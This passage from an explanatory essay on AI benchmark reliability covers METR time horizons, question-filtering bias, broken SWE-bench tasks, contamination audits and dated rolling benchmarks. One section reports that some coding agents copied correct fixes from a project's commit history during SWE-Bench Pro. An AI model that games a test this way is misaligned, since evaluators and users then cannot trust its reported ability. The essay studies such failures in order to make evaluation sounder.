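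A high value on the index also doesn't guarantee good results at work that its benchmarks don't cover. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's staff. None of the six, including the index's top two models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Measuring difficulty in human time

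The research non-profit METR measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person, which doesn't depend on earlier models. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model should complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

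log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human, in minutes. If a is 6 and b is 1, the model has a 50% chance of success on a 64-minute task, so its time horizon is 64 minutes. Its chance is 73% on a 32-minute task and 27% on a 128-minute task. The horizon describes the difficulty of the work, not the model's running time, which is usually much shorter.

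Human time gives the scale a unit people understand, and a new model doesn't change how long people took on the tasks. The scale also agrees fairly well with the other approach. Ho and colleagues found that their capability values explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons.

But human time is an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. They allowed the relation between human time and difficulty for models to be a curve, whereas METR had assumed a straight line. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was only slightly harder for models than a 2-minute one. An increase in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller advance than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both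 are tenfold. Comparing two generations by the ratio of their horizons will overstate progress in that lower range.

The human times are uncertain too. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated that accounting for failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that affects all the tasks similarly shifts every model's horizon in the same direction, so it affects comparisons between models much less than it affects a claim that a given model can do eight hours of work.

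Changes to the set of tasks affect comparisons more. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated its horizon estimates. The estimates for two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. The ratios of GPT-5's horizon to those of the two GPT-4 versions therefore grew by factors of 2.4 and 3.6, although none of the models had changed. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

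### When the tasks run out

A model's time horizon can be estimated accurately only if the model fails enough long tasks. By early 2026, the best models were passing most of METR's long tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explained that the set had few very long tasks and that the figures for how long humans take to complete them were more often guesses.

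Results also became more sensitive to the analysis. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its fitting method had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In June METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged the results consistent with the existing trend, relying partly on information from Anthropic.

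METR then built harder tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research and development were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the new tasks would take people far longer than the original ones and that some abilities were still improving exponentially. A horizon measured on the new tasks should not be compared with the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 to calculate a rate of progress, because the change of tasks may account for part of the difference. A fair comparison needs both models' results on the new tasks.

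Some of the new tasks also had no automatic check. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Two tasks that take a person the same number of hours can therefore differ greatly in difficulty for a model if one requires more judgement.

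### Questions kept because a model failed them

Benchmark builders often try to postpone saturation by discarding questions that existing models can answer. Before human experts reviewed the questions submitted to Humanity's Last Exam, the organisers tested each one on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1. They rejected an exact-answer question if any model got it right, but made some allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

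This filter is unfair to the models it uses. Suppose models A and B each answer any question correctly 30% of the time, purely by luck. The organisers put 1,000 questions to A and keep the 700 that it fails, so A scores 0% on those questions. B, which is no better, gets about 210 of them right, or 30%. If the organisers ran A again on those 700, it would also score about 30%. The entire difference arises because they took A's score from the same run that they used to choose the questions.

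Real models fail many questions consistently, which reduces this bias when A and B fail the same ones. If both models always answered the same 300 questions and always failed the other 700, B would score 0% on A's failures, the same as A. In general, if p is the chance that either model answers a particular question, B's expected score on the questions that A failed is

Σ p(1 − p) / Σ (1 − p)

with both sums taken over all the original questions. A question that the models always pass or always fail adds nothing to the top sum.

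METR's results for GPT-5 suggest how common consistent failures are. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time and varied on the rest. Suppose models A and B both follow this pattern on the same 900 questions, with a 50% chance on each of the 300 that vary. A fails the 300 questions that both models always fail and 150 of the 300 that vary. B should answer half of those 150 correctly, which gives it a score of about 17% on the 450 questions A failed. If both models had a 50% chance on every question instead, B would score about 50%.

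Running the filter several times reduces the bias further. If the organisers kept only questions that A failed in six separate runs, they would be left with the 300 consistent failures and about five of the others, and B would score less than 1%.

Consistent failures don't make the comparison fair if the two models fail different questions. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, A reliably answers only the 300 on chemistry and B only the 300 on law. Once the questions A answers correctly are removed, A scores 0% on every run, and B scores 300 out of 700, or 43%. Rerunning A removes the effect of luck but not the selection against its strengths. The fairest remedy is to exclude the filtering models from the ranking, or to compare them with later models on unfiltered questions.

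Comparisons are more equal between models that both came after the filter. Neither GPT-6 Astra nor Claude Fable 5.1 was used to select the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, so this kind of direct selection does not explain Fable 5.1's lead in OpenAI's launch table. Some bias could remain if new models inherit the weaknesses of their predecessors, but both developers had earlier models in the filter. Comparisons between either model and GPT-4o are less trustworthy because GPT-4o was part of the filter.

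### Saturation and faulty questions

Discarding the questions that models can answer also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong answer in the key, and a strong model solves 80% of the other 950. The model misses 190 sound questions and is also marked wrong on all 50 faulty ones, because its correct answers don't match the key. Faulty questions rise from 5% of the original set to 21% of the 240 that remain.

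On ordinary benchmarks too, faulty questions make up a growing share of the unsolved ones as models improve, because the models solve the sound ones. A plateau at 90% may mean that the models have stopped improving, or that the answer key is wrong for the remaining 10% of questions. Score differences shrink near the ceiling even when every question is sound. In Epoch's formula, a small gain in capability raises the score s by an amount proportional to s(1 − s), so the increase at 95% is about a fifth of the increase at 50%, and at 99% it is about a twenty-fifth.

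SWE-Bench Pro shows how much faulty tasks can obscure. OpenAI had recommended it after finding flaws and contamination in SWE-bench Verified. Models must add a feature to an existing program and pass hidden tests. On the 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the tasks and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026).

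An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty. For each one, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the program, and a researcher made the final judgement. This process identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

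There were four kinds of fault. Some tests demanded details of the solution that the prompt had not mentioned. Some prompts left out requirements that a programmer could not reasonably infer, and others were misleading. Other tests checked so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution could pass.

A model that scores 80.3% passes 587 tasks and fails 144. Even if all its failures were among the 200 tasks that the agents' review identified, it must have passed at least 56 of those tasks. Lenient tests could explain some of these passes, but the agents' review found such tests in only 4.1% of the benchmark, or about 30 tasks, so at least 26 passes need another explanation. By the engineers' count, the model passed at least 105 broken tasks, and lenient tests were the most common complaint for about 69 tasks.

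Several things could account for the rest. A model may guess an unstated requirement from the conventions of the surrounding code, or it may have seen the original solution in training. A task may also have more than one fault, or the reviewers may have called a difficult but possible task broken. OpenAI's totals are not enough to tell these explanations apart, and doing so would require examining the solutions that passed.

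The headline score is therefore a poor measure of performance on the valid tasks. If the model passed all 200 broken tasks, it solved 387 of the 531 valid ones, or 73%. If it passed only 56 broken tasks, it solved all 531 valid ones. The earlier model, at 23.3%, passed 170 tasks and so solved at most 32% of the valid ones. The best score on valid tasks thus rose by at least about 41 percentage points, so most of the progress is real. But two models at 76% and 80% differ by only about 30 tasks, and the 200 broken tasks could easily reverse their order.

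The audit may also have missed some faults. OpenAI closely reviewed only the 286 flagged tasks, and its automated filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which make unfair failures easier to find than undeserved passes. The engineers' higher count of lenient tests also suggests that the audit may have missed some undeserved passes.

Correcting a benchmark need not change the ranking. In June 2026, Epoch AI revised FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of its problems. Scores rose, but the models' order stayed similar, as we would expect if the errors had lowered all the models' scores to about the same degree. Suppose the answer key was wrong for 42 of 100 problems. A model that could solve 60% of sound problems would score 35%, and one that could solve 40% would score 23%. If the repaired problems were as hard as the others, the models would score 60% and 40% after correction,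 so their order would stay the same while the gap grew from 12 points to 20.

Old and new FrontierMath scores are therefore not comparable, even if each version ranks models reliably. A later model that scores 60% on the revised problems might be no better than an earlier one that scored 35% on the originals. On a scale like Epoch's, it is safest to enter the two versions as separate benchmarks, each with its own difficulty.

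### Repair, rescore or retire

A benchmark needs repair when strong models consistently fail a question for reasons unrelated to its subject. A useful sign is that several models from different developers give the same answer and the key marks it wrong. Another is that a model passes the hidden tests but an engineer can see that the feature doesn't work. Reviewers should examine a random sample of passes as well as failures, since reviewing only failures will mostly raise scores. If a repair changes the question, every model in the comparison has to be rerun on it.

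Rescoring is enough when a question was sound and only its grading was wrong. Testers can then apply the corrected key to saved answers, including those of models that are no longer available. They can also remove faulty questions and recalculate every model's score on the rest. It is best to decide which questions to remove without knowing which models passed them, because each removal helps some models and hurts others.

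Retiring a benchmark makes sense when the best models differ by no more than repeated runs do, or when most of the remaining failures are due to faulty questions. It is also the better choice when there are too many faulty tasks to fix. A benchmark that no longer separates the leading models may still be useful for smaller ones. Its old results should stay in the record even if it is retired, because scales like Epoch's depend on them to connect early models with later ones.

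## Checking whether a model has seen the test

A model that passes a broken task may have guessed what the hidden tests wanted, or it may have remembered the original solution. Remembering can raise scores on sound tasks too. Suppose 20 of a benchmark's 100 questions leaked into Model A's training data. A passes 95% of those and 60% of the other 80, so its score is

0.20 × 95% + 0.80 × 60% = 67%

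Model B has seen none of the questions and scores 65%. Model A ranks first, although B would probably score five points higher than A on questions that neither had seen.

The leak added 0.20 × (95 − 60), or 7 points, to A's score. Fifteen leaked questions would have been enough to put A ahead. A stronger model gains less from the same leak, because it would have answered most of the questions correctly anyway. A model that answers 90% of unseen questions correctly would gain only 1 point.

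### How tests leak

The simplest leak is a verbatim copy of the benchmark in the training data. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of the shortcuts AI agents take, cites earlier findings that reworded questions can get past filters that look for matching text. It also cites evidence that leaks can come through other datasets derived from a benchmark.

A model can also learn the answers without seeing the benchmark. Many programming benchmarks take their tasks from bugs that open-source projects have already fixed, so the fixes are in the projects' public code and often in their release notes.

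Practice on the same type of task also raises scores. A developer might add thousands of multiple-choice questions to the training data, or choose the data mix that does best on benchmarks. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) distinguish such practice from leaking the test itself. They regard the practice as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but show that it can distort comparisons between models.

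Finally, a model may find the answers during the test, through web search or in a project's version history. A training cutoff does not prevent this.

### Searching the training data

A developer can search its own training data for text from the benchmark. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes such a search of tasks used to train agents. The researchers compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, or about five million pairs. They looked for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks that meant the same thing in different words.

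The search compared full problem statements but left out the reference answers, so it could miss a training document that contained only a solution. It also covered only those 1,535 tasks. A team that starts from somebody else's pretrained model usually can't check what that model was trained on, and outsiders can't search a closed model's training data.

Even a clear match proves only that the model could have learned the text. Showing that it did requires testing the model itself.

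### Prompting models to recall the answers

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit that tested models' memory directly. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. Each task gives the model a bug report and the code as it stood before the fix. The model's solution must pass hidden tests, which check that the bug is fixed and that nothing else has broken. OpenAI chose the 500 tasks in 2024, after three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidates.

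The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether this was due to limits in the models or faults in the tasks. It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

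In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. For example, the tests for one task import a function called `get_annotation`, whose name the model would have to guess. In another 26, the tests covered more than the description did. One task's description mentions a single bug in the mathematics library SymPy, but its tests also cover two other bugs that the original programmers fixed at the same time. The remaining seven had other faults.

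These faults give contaminated models an advantage, because a model that has memorized the original fix can meet the unstated requirements. If all 82 tasks were impossible without such knowledge, an uncontaminated model could score at most 83.6%. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning included the approximate version of the web framework Django that introduced it. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months, though GPT-5.2 may have guessed some of the requirements.

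OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had each task's ID, description, original fix and tests. It had 15 turns to draw out details, and could vary its instructions and questions or supply the first words of the answer. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had appeared, and GPT-5 adjusted its approach. When the evidence of contamination looked strong, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the details away. OpenAI's staff reviewed the examples it published.

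All three models reproduced material from some tasks:

- GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for a Django bug from the task's ID and a fragment of the bug report.
- Claude Opus 4.5 identified the file and method behind a change to the astronomy library Astropy. It also quoted the four lines of code that the change affected and the comment above them.
- Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a bug report and its fix, including the line numbers, from the task's ID alone.

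This is strong evidence that each model had seen at least some of the material, since a model is unlikely to guess a programmer's comment word for word. It doesn't show how much the exposure raised any model's score. OpenAI didn't say how many tasks each model could recall, so the audit can't be used to rank the three by exposure. OpenAI also acknowledged that the models probably differed considerably in ability, which may affect how well they respond to such questioning.

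Recall under persistent questioning also differs from recall during a normal test. A model may recite a fix only when GPT-5 supplies the right hint, or may benefit from having read a fix that it can't recite. The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3, so it is weak evidence about the other 362.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. At the time, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Its questioning of models had found fewer and milder signs of contamination on that benchmark, and no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word.

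### Rewriting the questions

If a model has memorised a question, changing the question should lower its score. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested this in January by contaminating models on purpose, in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They trained language models from scratch on web text, to which they had added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH benchmark's test set, which consists of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The models were tiny by current standards, with between 34 million and 344 million parameters.

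With 10 or fewer copies of the test in their training text, the models scored about as badly as models that had not seen it. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to near the maximum. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text.

Schaeffer and colleagues then rewrote the problems in two ways, changing only the wording in one version and only the numbers in the other. The contaminated models' scores fell to almost zero on both versions, the same as those of clean models. The contaminated models had memorised solutions without learning any mathematics they could use elsewhere.

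The result is harder to apply to a frontier model, which can solve many of the rewritten problems without having seen the originals. If its score falls, the new version may just be harder. Testers need to compare it with a model that they have good reason to think has not seen the test. If the frontier model falls from 67% to 60% on the rewritten questions while the comparison model stays at 65%, a leak is a plausible explanation. If both fall by seven points, the rewritten questions are probably harder. A capable model may still recognise a reworded problem and recall the answer, so changing the numbers is a stronger check than changing the wording.

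In the same experiments, including a single copy of the test set in the training data made almost all the models better at predicting the reference solutions than Schaeffer and colleagues estimated a clean model could ever become, but it barely changed their scores. Evidence like OpenAI's that a model has seen a test therefore doesn't directly show how many points the model gained.

Memorised solutions were also fragile. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. A model that can solve the problem without memorisation can often recover from an odd choice of word, but one that relies on memory has to reproduce the whole solution without a mistake. If it gets each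 token right 99% of the time, it completes a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution 2% of the time.

A sharp fall in score at a higher temperature is therefore a warning sign, but Schaeffer and colleagues showed this only for small models on one benchmark. They trained just one model for each combination of size and number of copies. The threshold of about 100 copies may not apply to frontier models, because larger models benefited more from the same number of copies, while training on additional fresh text weakened the effect.

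### Comparing older and newer questions

Testers can also compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff, as OpenAI did with its two versions of ExploitBench. Testing a second model with an earlier cutoff helps separate the effect of having seen the questions from the effect of some questions being harder. In this example, model A's training data ends in January and model B's in June.

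| Model | Questions published in March | Questions published in August | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (January cutoff) | 60% | 52% | 8 points |
| B (June cutoff) | 70% | 55% | 15 points |

Model A could not have trained on either set, so its 8-point fall suggests that the August questions are harder. Model B fell 15 points, and the extra 7 may reflect exposure to the March questions. B's lead over A is 10 points on the March questions and 3 on the August questions.

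This estimate is uncertain. If each set has 200 questions, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The extra fall combines four such scores, so its standard error is about 7 points, as large as the fall. The actual standard error is probably somewhat smaller because both models answer the same questions, but testers would still need several times as many questions to draw a firm conclusion.

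The method can also miss leaks, because a question first published in August may closely resemble one from 2024. It can falsely indicate a leak too, as B may do well on the March questions after learning about that spring's events, without having seen the questions.

*SSP-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing models' safety, security and privacy, compares rankings on an existing benchmark with rankings on newly written questions about the same subject. It treats disagreement between the two rankings as a reason to investigate. It attributes the disagreement to the benchmark's construction if it is concentrated in a few topics, and to weaknesses in particular models if it is spread evenly across topics.

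### Rescoring without the suspect questions

Testers can remove suspect questions and recalculate the scores. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that leaderboards should publish their leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset. Developers have only partly done this.

In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, and OpenAI reported 58.6% for GPT-5.5. Anthropic said in a footnote that its "memorization screens flag a subset of problems" in its SWE-bench results, and that Opus 4.7's improvement over Opus 4.6 held when it excluded those problems. The blogger ddxgz objected in *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* that Anthropic had neither identified the problems nor given the score without them.

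The objection is a good one, especially for a reader choosing between Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The footnote compares two Anthropic models, which may have seen much of the same material. On the 731 public tasks, the 5.7-point gap between Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 would be about 42 tasks. The reader can't tell whether the flagged tasks could account for that gap without knowing how many Anthropic flagged.

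According to R&D World, OpenAI's table for GPT-5.5 marked SWE-Bench Pro with a note about "evidence of memorization" but gave no results without the affected tasks. Anthropic had disclosed more for its Mythos model, publishing results rescored on filtered sets of tasks, where the model kept its lead.

A rescored result is only as reliable as the screen that selects the questions. In the example at the start of this section, A had seen 20 of 100 questions. If the screen catches five of them, A scores 65.5% on the remaining 95 and still appears to beat B. A falls behind only if the screen catches at least seven. A claim that a lead "holds" after filtering therefore means little unless the developer also reports how well the screen detects known leaks.

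A screen can also be too strict. Many bugs have an obvious short fix, so a model may produce the original code without having seen it. Removing these tasks takes away mostly correct answers and unfairly lowers the model's score. Testers should screen all the models in the same way, remove any question flagged for any model, and report results for both a strict and a lenient screen. If the models' ranking changes between the two, the benchmark results don't establish which model is better.

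### Answers found during the test

None of these methods is designed to catch a model that looks up the answer during the test. Programming tasks often give the model a copy of a project and its version history, which records every saved change (called a commit). If the history includes commits made after the bug report, the model can find the fix with a simple command.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its Coding Agent Index in mid-June 2026 because it found that some models had copied the correct solution from a project's commit history. Artificial Analysis replaced the benchmark with Datacurve's DeepSWE.

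The change reordered the leading agents. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Claude Code with Fable 5 took first place with 77. Codex had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro but between 64 and 84 on other tests.

That pattern would make sense if other agents had copied more fixes than Codex did, but the new ranking doesn't prove it, because DeepSWE uses different tasks and many SWE-Bench Pro tasks were faulty. A direct test would rerun the same agents on the same tasks with the later history deleted. Counting every copied answer as a failure would be too harsh, since the agent might have solved some of those tasks without copying.

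Web search creates a similar problem if a benchmark's questions and answers are online. Testers can check the logs for searches that name the benchmark or pages that contain its questions. This check may miss a page that discusses the answer in different words. The logs also don't show whether the model needed the information on the pages it opened.

A model that looks up an answer isn't necessarily cheating. Programmers read version histories as part of their work, and a harness that leaves the fix in the history may not forbid reading it. But the score then partly measures how well the model searches, and the comparison is unfair if one model's harness exposes the answers and another's does not.

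### Can rankings survive contamination?

The strongest defence of benchmarks is that their rankings can be trusted even though their scores are unreliable. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist, sets out this view in an essay, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems). His new book on benchmarks prompted Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

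Hardt's main evidence comes from image recognition in the 2010s. Models' scores often changed when researchers switched to another dataset, even a similar one, but the order of the models mostly stayed the same. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data that matched the leading benchmark, ImageNet, in size but was designed to be as different from it as possible otherwise. When they trained the main models of the period on ImageNot from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

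In that experiment all the models learned from the same data, but developers of language models choose their own. Hardt accepts that this threatens the rankings, because a worse model may score higher if its training prepared it better for the test. The proposed remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same practice material before testing it.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, including Hardt, tried this on 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They compared models trained before and after November 2023 on two benchmarks: MMLU, which tests general knowledge, and GSM8K, which tests school mathematics. To allow for differences in computing power, they fitted the equation

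A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is the model's accuracy, C is the computing power used in pretraining, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. Once log C passes the threshold c, scores rise above r at a rate given by α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal computing power.

The newer models' advantage was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. After all the models had trained on the same practice questions, it shrank to a statistically insignificant 0.5 points on each. The researchers also recreated the gap by training only some of the older models on practice questions, which put those models 8.6 and 22.3 points ahead of the others. Giving all of the older models the same further training removed nearly all of that lead.

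Another experiment suggested that newer models had gained more from practice than from leaked questions. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant advantage over older ones when the test measured which answer the model gave the highest probability of following the question. They had a large advantage when the same questions were presented as multiple choice, in the style of MMLU. Memorised answers would probably have helped in both formats.

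In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They measured how closely different benchmarks' rankings agreed using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Preparing the models equally raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks then put a pair of models in the same order 88% of the time on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

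The choice of practice material can introduce its own bias. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one model on four different sets of mathematical examples, and its accuracy on the benchmark MATH500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the set. Their proposed method needs only one example with a known answer. The model then practises on the benchmark's own questions, treating its most frequent answer to each as correct.

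With this method, MATH500 results varied by less than a point depending on the example chosen. In another comparison, models fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning led their base model by an average of 27 points. The lead nearly vanished once every model had gone through the same preparation, although some models that had learned from a stronger model's answers kept an advantage.

This is good evidence that uneven practice distorts rankings and that equal practice can largely correct them, but much weaker evidence about leaked answers. Suppose equal preparation raises A from 60% to 66% on unseen questions and B from 65% to 71%. If A retains the 20 leaked answers and passes 95% of those questions, it scores 71.8% and stays ahead of B. Further training may erase some memorised answers, as Schaeffer and colleagues found in their heavily contaminated small models, but it can't be assumed to erase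 them all. Wang and Heckel's method might even reinforce them, since a memorised answer is likely to be the one the model gives most often.

A leak that affects all models equally can leave their ranking unchanged. If B had also seen the same 20 questions and passed 95% of them, it would have scored 71% to A's 67% in the original example. The order would be correct, though the gap would have shrunk from five points to four. The order reverses when the weaker model's gain from exposure exceeds the stronger model's by more than the true gap between them. Frontier models often differ by only a few points, so a small leak could be enough to reverse their order.

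Testing models after equal preparation also measures something different from an ordinary test. It suits a company that plans to fine-tune a model for its own work. A customer who will use the model as released may reasonably prefer one that has already had more practice, if that practice helps with the customer's tasks.

Outsiders can't try the remedy on many frontier models. Zhang and colleagues tested models with no more than 14 billion parameters. They note that some commercial providers don't easily allow fine-tuning and that many benchmarks no longer come with practice data. Anyone who defends a ranking of closed models on Hardt's grounds therefore has to assume that the models had similar exposure, which only their developers can check.

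## Using tests written after training or kept secret

An evaluator who won't assume that both models had equal exposure to a test needs tasks that neither could have seen. Anyone can inspect tasks written after both models finished training, but such tasks are few, and the next models could have seen them. Secret tasks last longer, but outsiders have to trust whoever keeps them. A program can generate new puzzles for every run at almost no cost, but only puzzles that a program can also grade. Contests and users' prompts constantly supply new material, but the evaluator doesn't control how difficult it is.

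### Rolling windows

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects problems from contests on three programming websites and records the date of each contest. Evaluators test a model only on problems dated after its training cutoff. The test period moves forward as new contests take place. By May 2024 the collection held 511 problems, 349 of them from September 2023 or later.

Sorting problems by publication date revealed some suspicious results. DeepSeek's coding model did much worse on problems published after August 2023, and GPT-4o did much worse on those published after October 2023. Both models faced the same problems, but each declined close to its own release or cutoff date, so harder problems are unlikely to explain the drops.

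A LiveCodeBench score means little without the dates of its problems, because the benchmark can test newer models on unseen problems only if it keeps adding recent ones. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, reported results in September 2026 on LiveCodeBench's sixth release, whose problems end in April 2025. GPT-6 Astra's training data extends a year past that date, so the release has no problems published after Astra's training data ends.

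SWE-rebench, from the technology company Nebius, applies the same idea to bugs in real software projects. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes an automated pipeline that supplies fresh tasks, and a fixed setup that gives every model the same simple agent and prompts. For February 2026, SWE-rebench (2026) used 57 tasks from 46 projects. Claude Opus 4.6 led with 65.3%, while GPT-5.2 scored 64.4% and the open model GLM-5 62.8%.

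The leaderboard lists standard errors of 0.7 to 1.9 points for these scores, which are too small to account for the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Opus 4.6 solved 34 of the 57 tasks in all five runs and 17 in none. A different set of 57 tasks could easily have changed its score by 6 points, so the order of the top models is uncertain.

Scores from different windows aren't comparable either. Kimi K2 Thinking beat Kimi K2.5 by 43.8% to 37.9% in January, but K2.5 led by 58.5% to 57.4% in February. By then SWE-rebench had changed the tasks, removed an 80-step limit, dropped the worked demonstrations from the prompt and, for some tasks, begun supplying the names of functions the tests call. The scores don't show how much each change contributed.

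MathArena, from ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, has the most recent results. It began with mathematics contests but had retired them by 2026 because of saturation and contamination concerns. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes their replacement, ArXivMath, which takes questions from new research papers every month. An AI model picks suitable papers, then writes and checks questions that each have a single answer, and a person reviews them. Because the papers are public, the models being tested have no internet access.

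An edition costs about $100 in model calls and a day of human review, and MathArena retires it after three months. Even so, it skipped July 2026 for lack of money to create and run the test. These are the scores on the three latest editions:

| Model | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.5% | 91.5% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.0% | 82.1% | 79.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.5% | 87.7% | 83.0% |
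| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.9% | 64.2% | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 43.9% | 45.3% | 38.3% |

GPT-6.1 Sol leads every month. Opus 5.5 beats Gemini in August and trails it afterwards, but each edition has only about 50 questions, too few to show which is better. Kimi lost 18.5 points in October, while the others lost between 1 and 7. A leak in the earlier editions could explain Kimi's larger drop, but so could chance or a set of questions that Kimi happened to be worse at. Dekoninck and colleagues report that a model's scores on editions from before and after its release are almost always very consistent, which is somewhat reassuring.

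### How far to trust a cutoff

A lower score on questions from after a model's training cutoff doesn't prove a leak. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested five leading models on forecasting questions whose outcomes became known at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none could have trained on the outcomes. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions than on the later ones, a pattern auditors usually read as a sign of a leak.

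The likely reason is that a model knows most about the period just before its cutoff, and this knowledge goes stale. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't separate staleness from leakage, however many questions the evaluator adds. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't show that a model is uncontaminated. The evaluator needs outside information, such as scores from a second model that is known to be uncontaminated and benefits equally from recent knowledge. If the second model is too weak to benefit, the comparison overstates leakage.

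The answer to a forecasting question can also leak through a news report of the outcome in the training data, without the question itself appearing there. Even a vague memory of the report can give a model most of the benefit of knowing the outcome, since moving a forecast halfway to the truth cuts its squared error by 75%.

Staleness probably matters less for mathematics than for forecasting. It may matter for programming, where software libraries change every few months.

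When a developer doesn't publish a cutoff, Jain and colleagues use the model's release date instead. SWE-rebench puts a red warning on any result that includes tasks older than the model's release. Using the release date is cautious, because training data usually ends well before release. GPT-5.4, dated 5 March 2026, gets the warning on any result that includes February tasks, though it may have seen none of them. Using a published cutoff allows a longer window but carries more risk, because the cutoff may be approximate or cover only the main stage of training.

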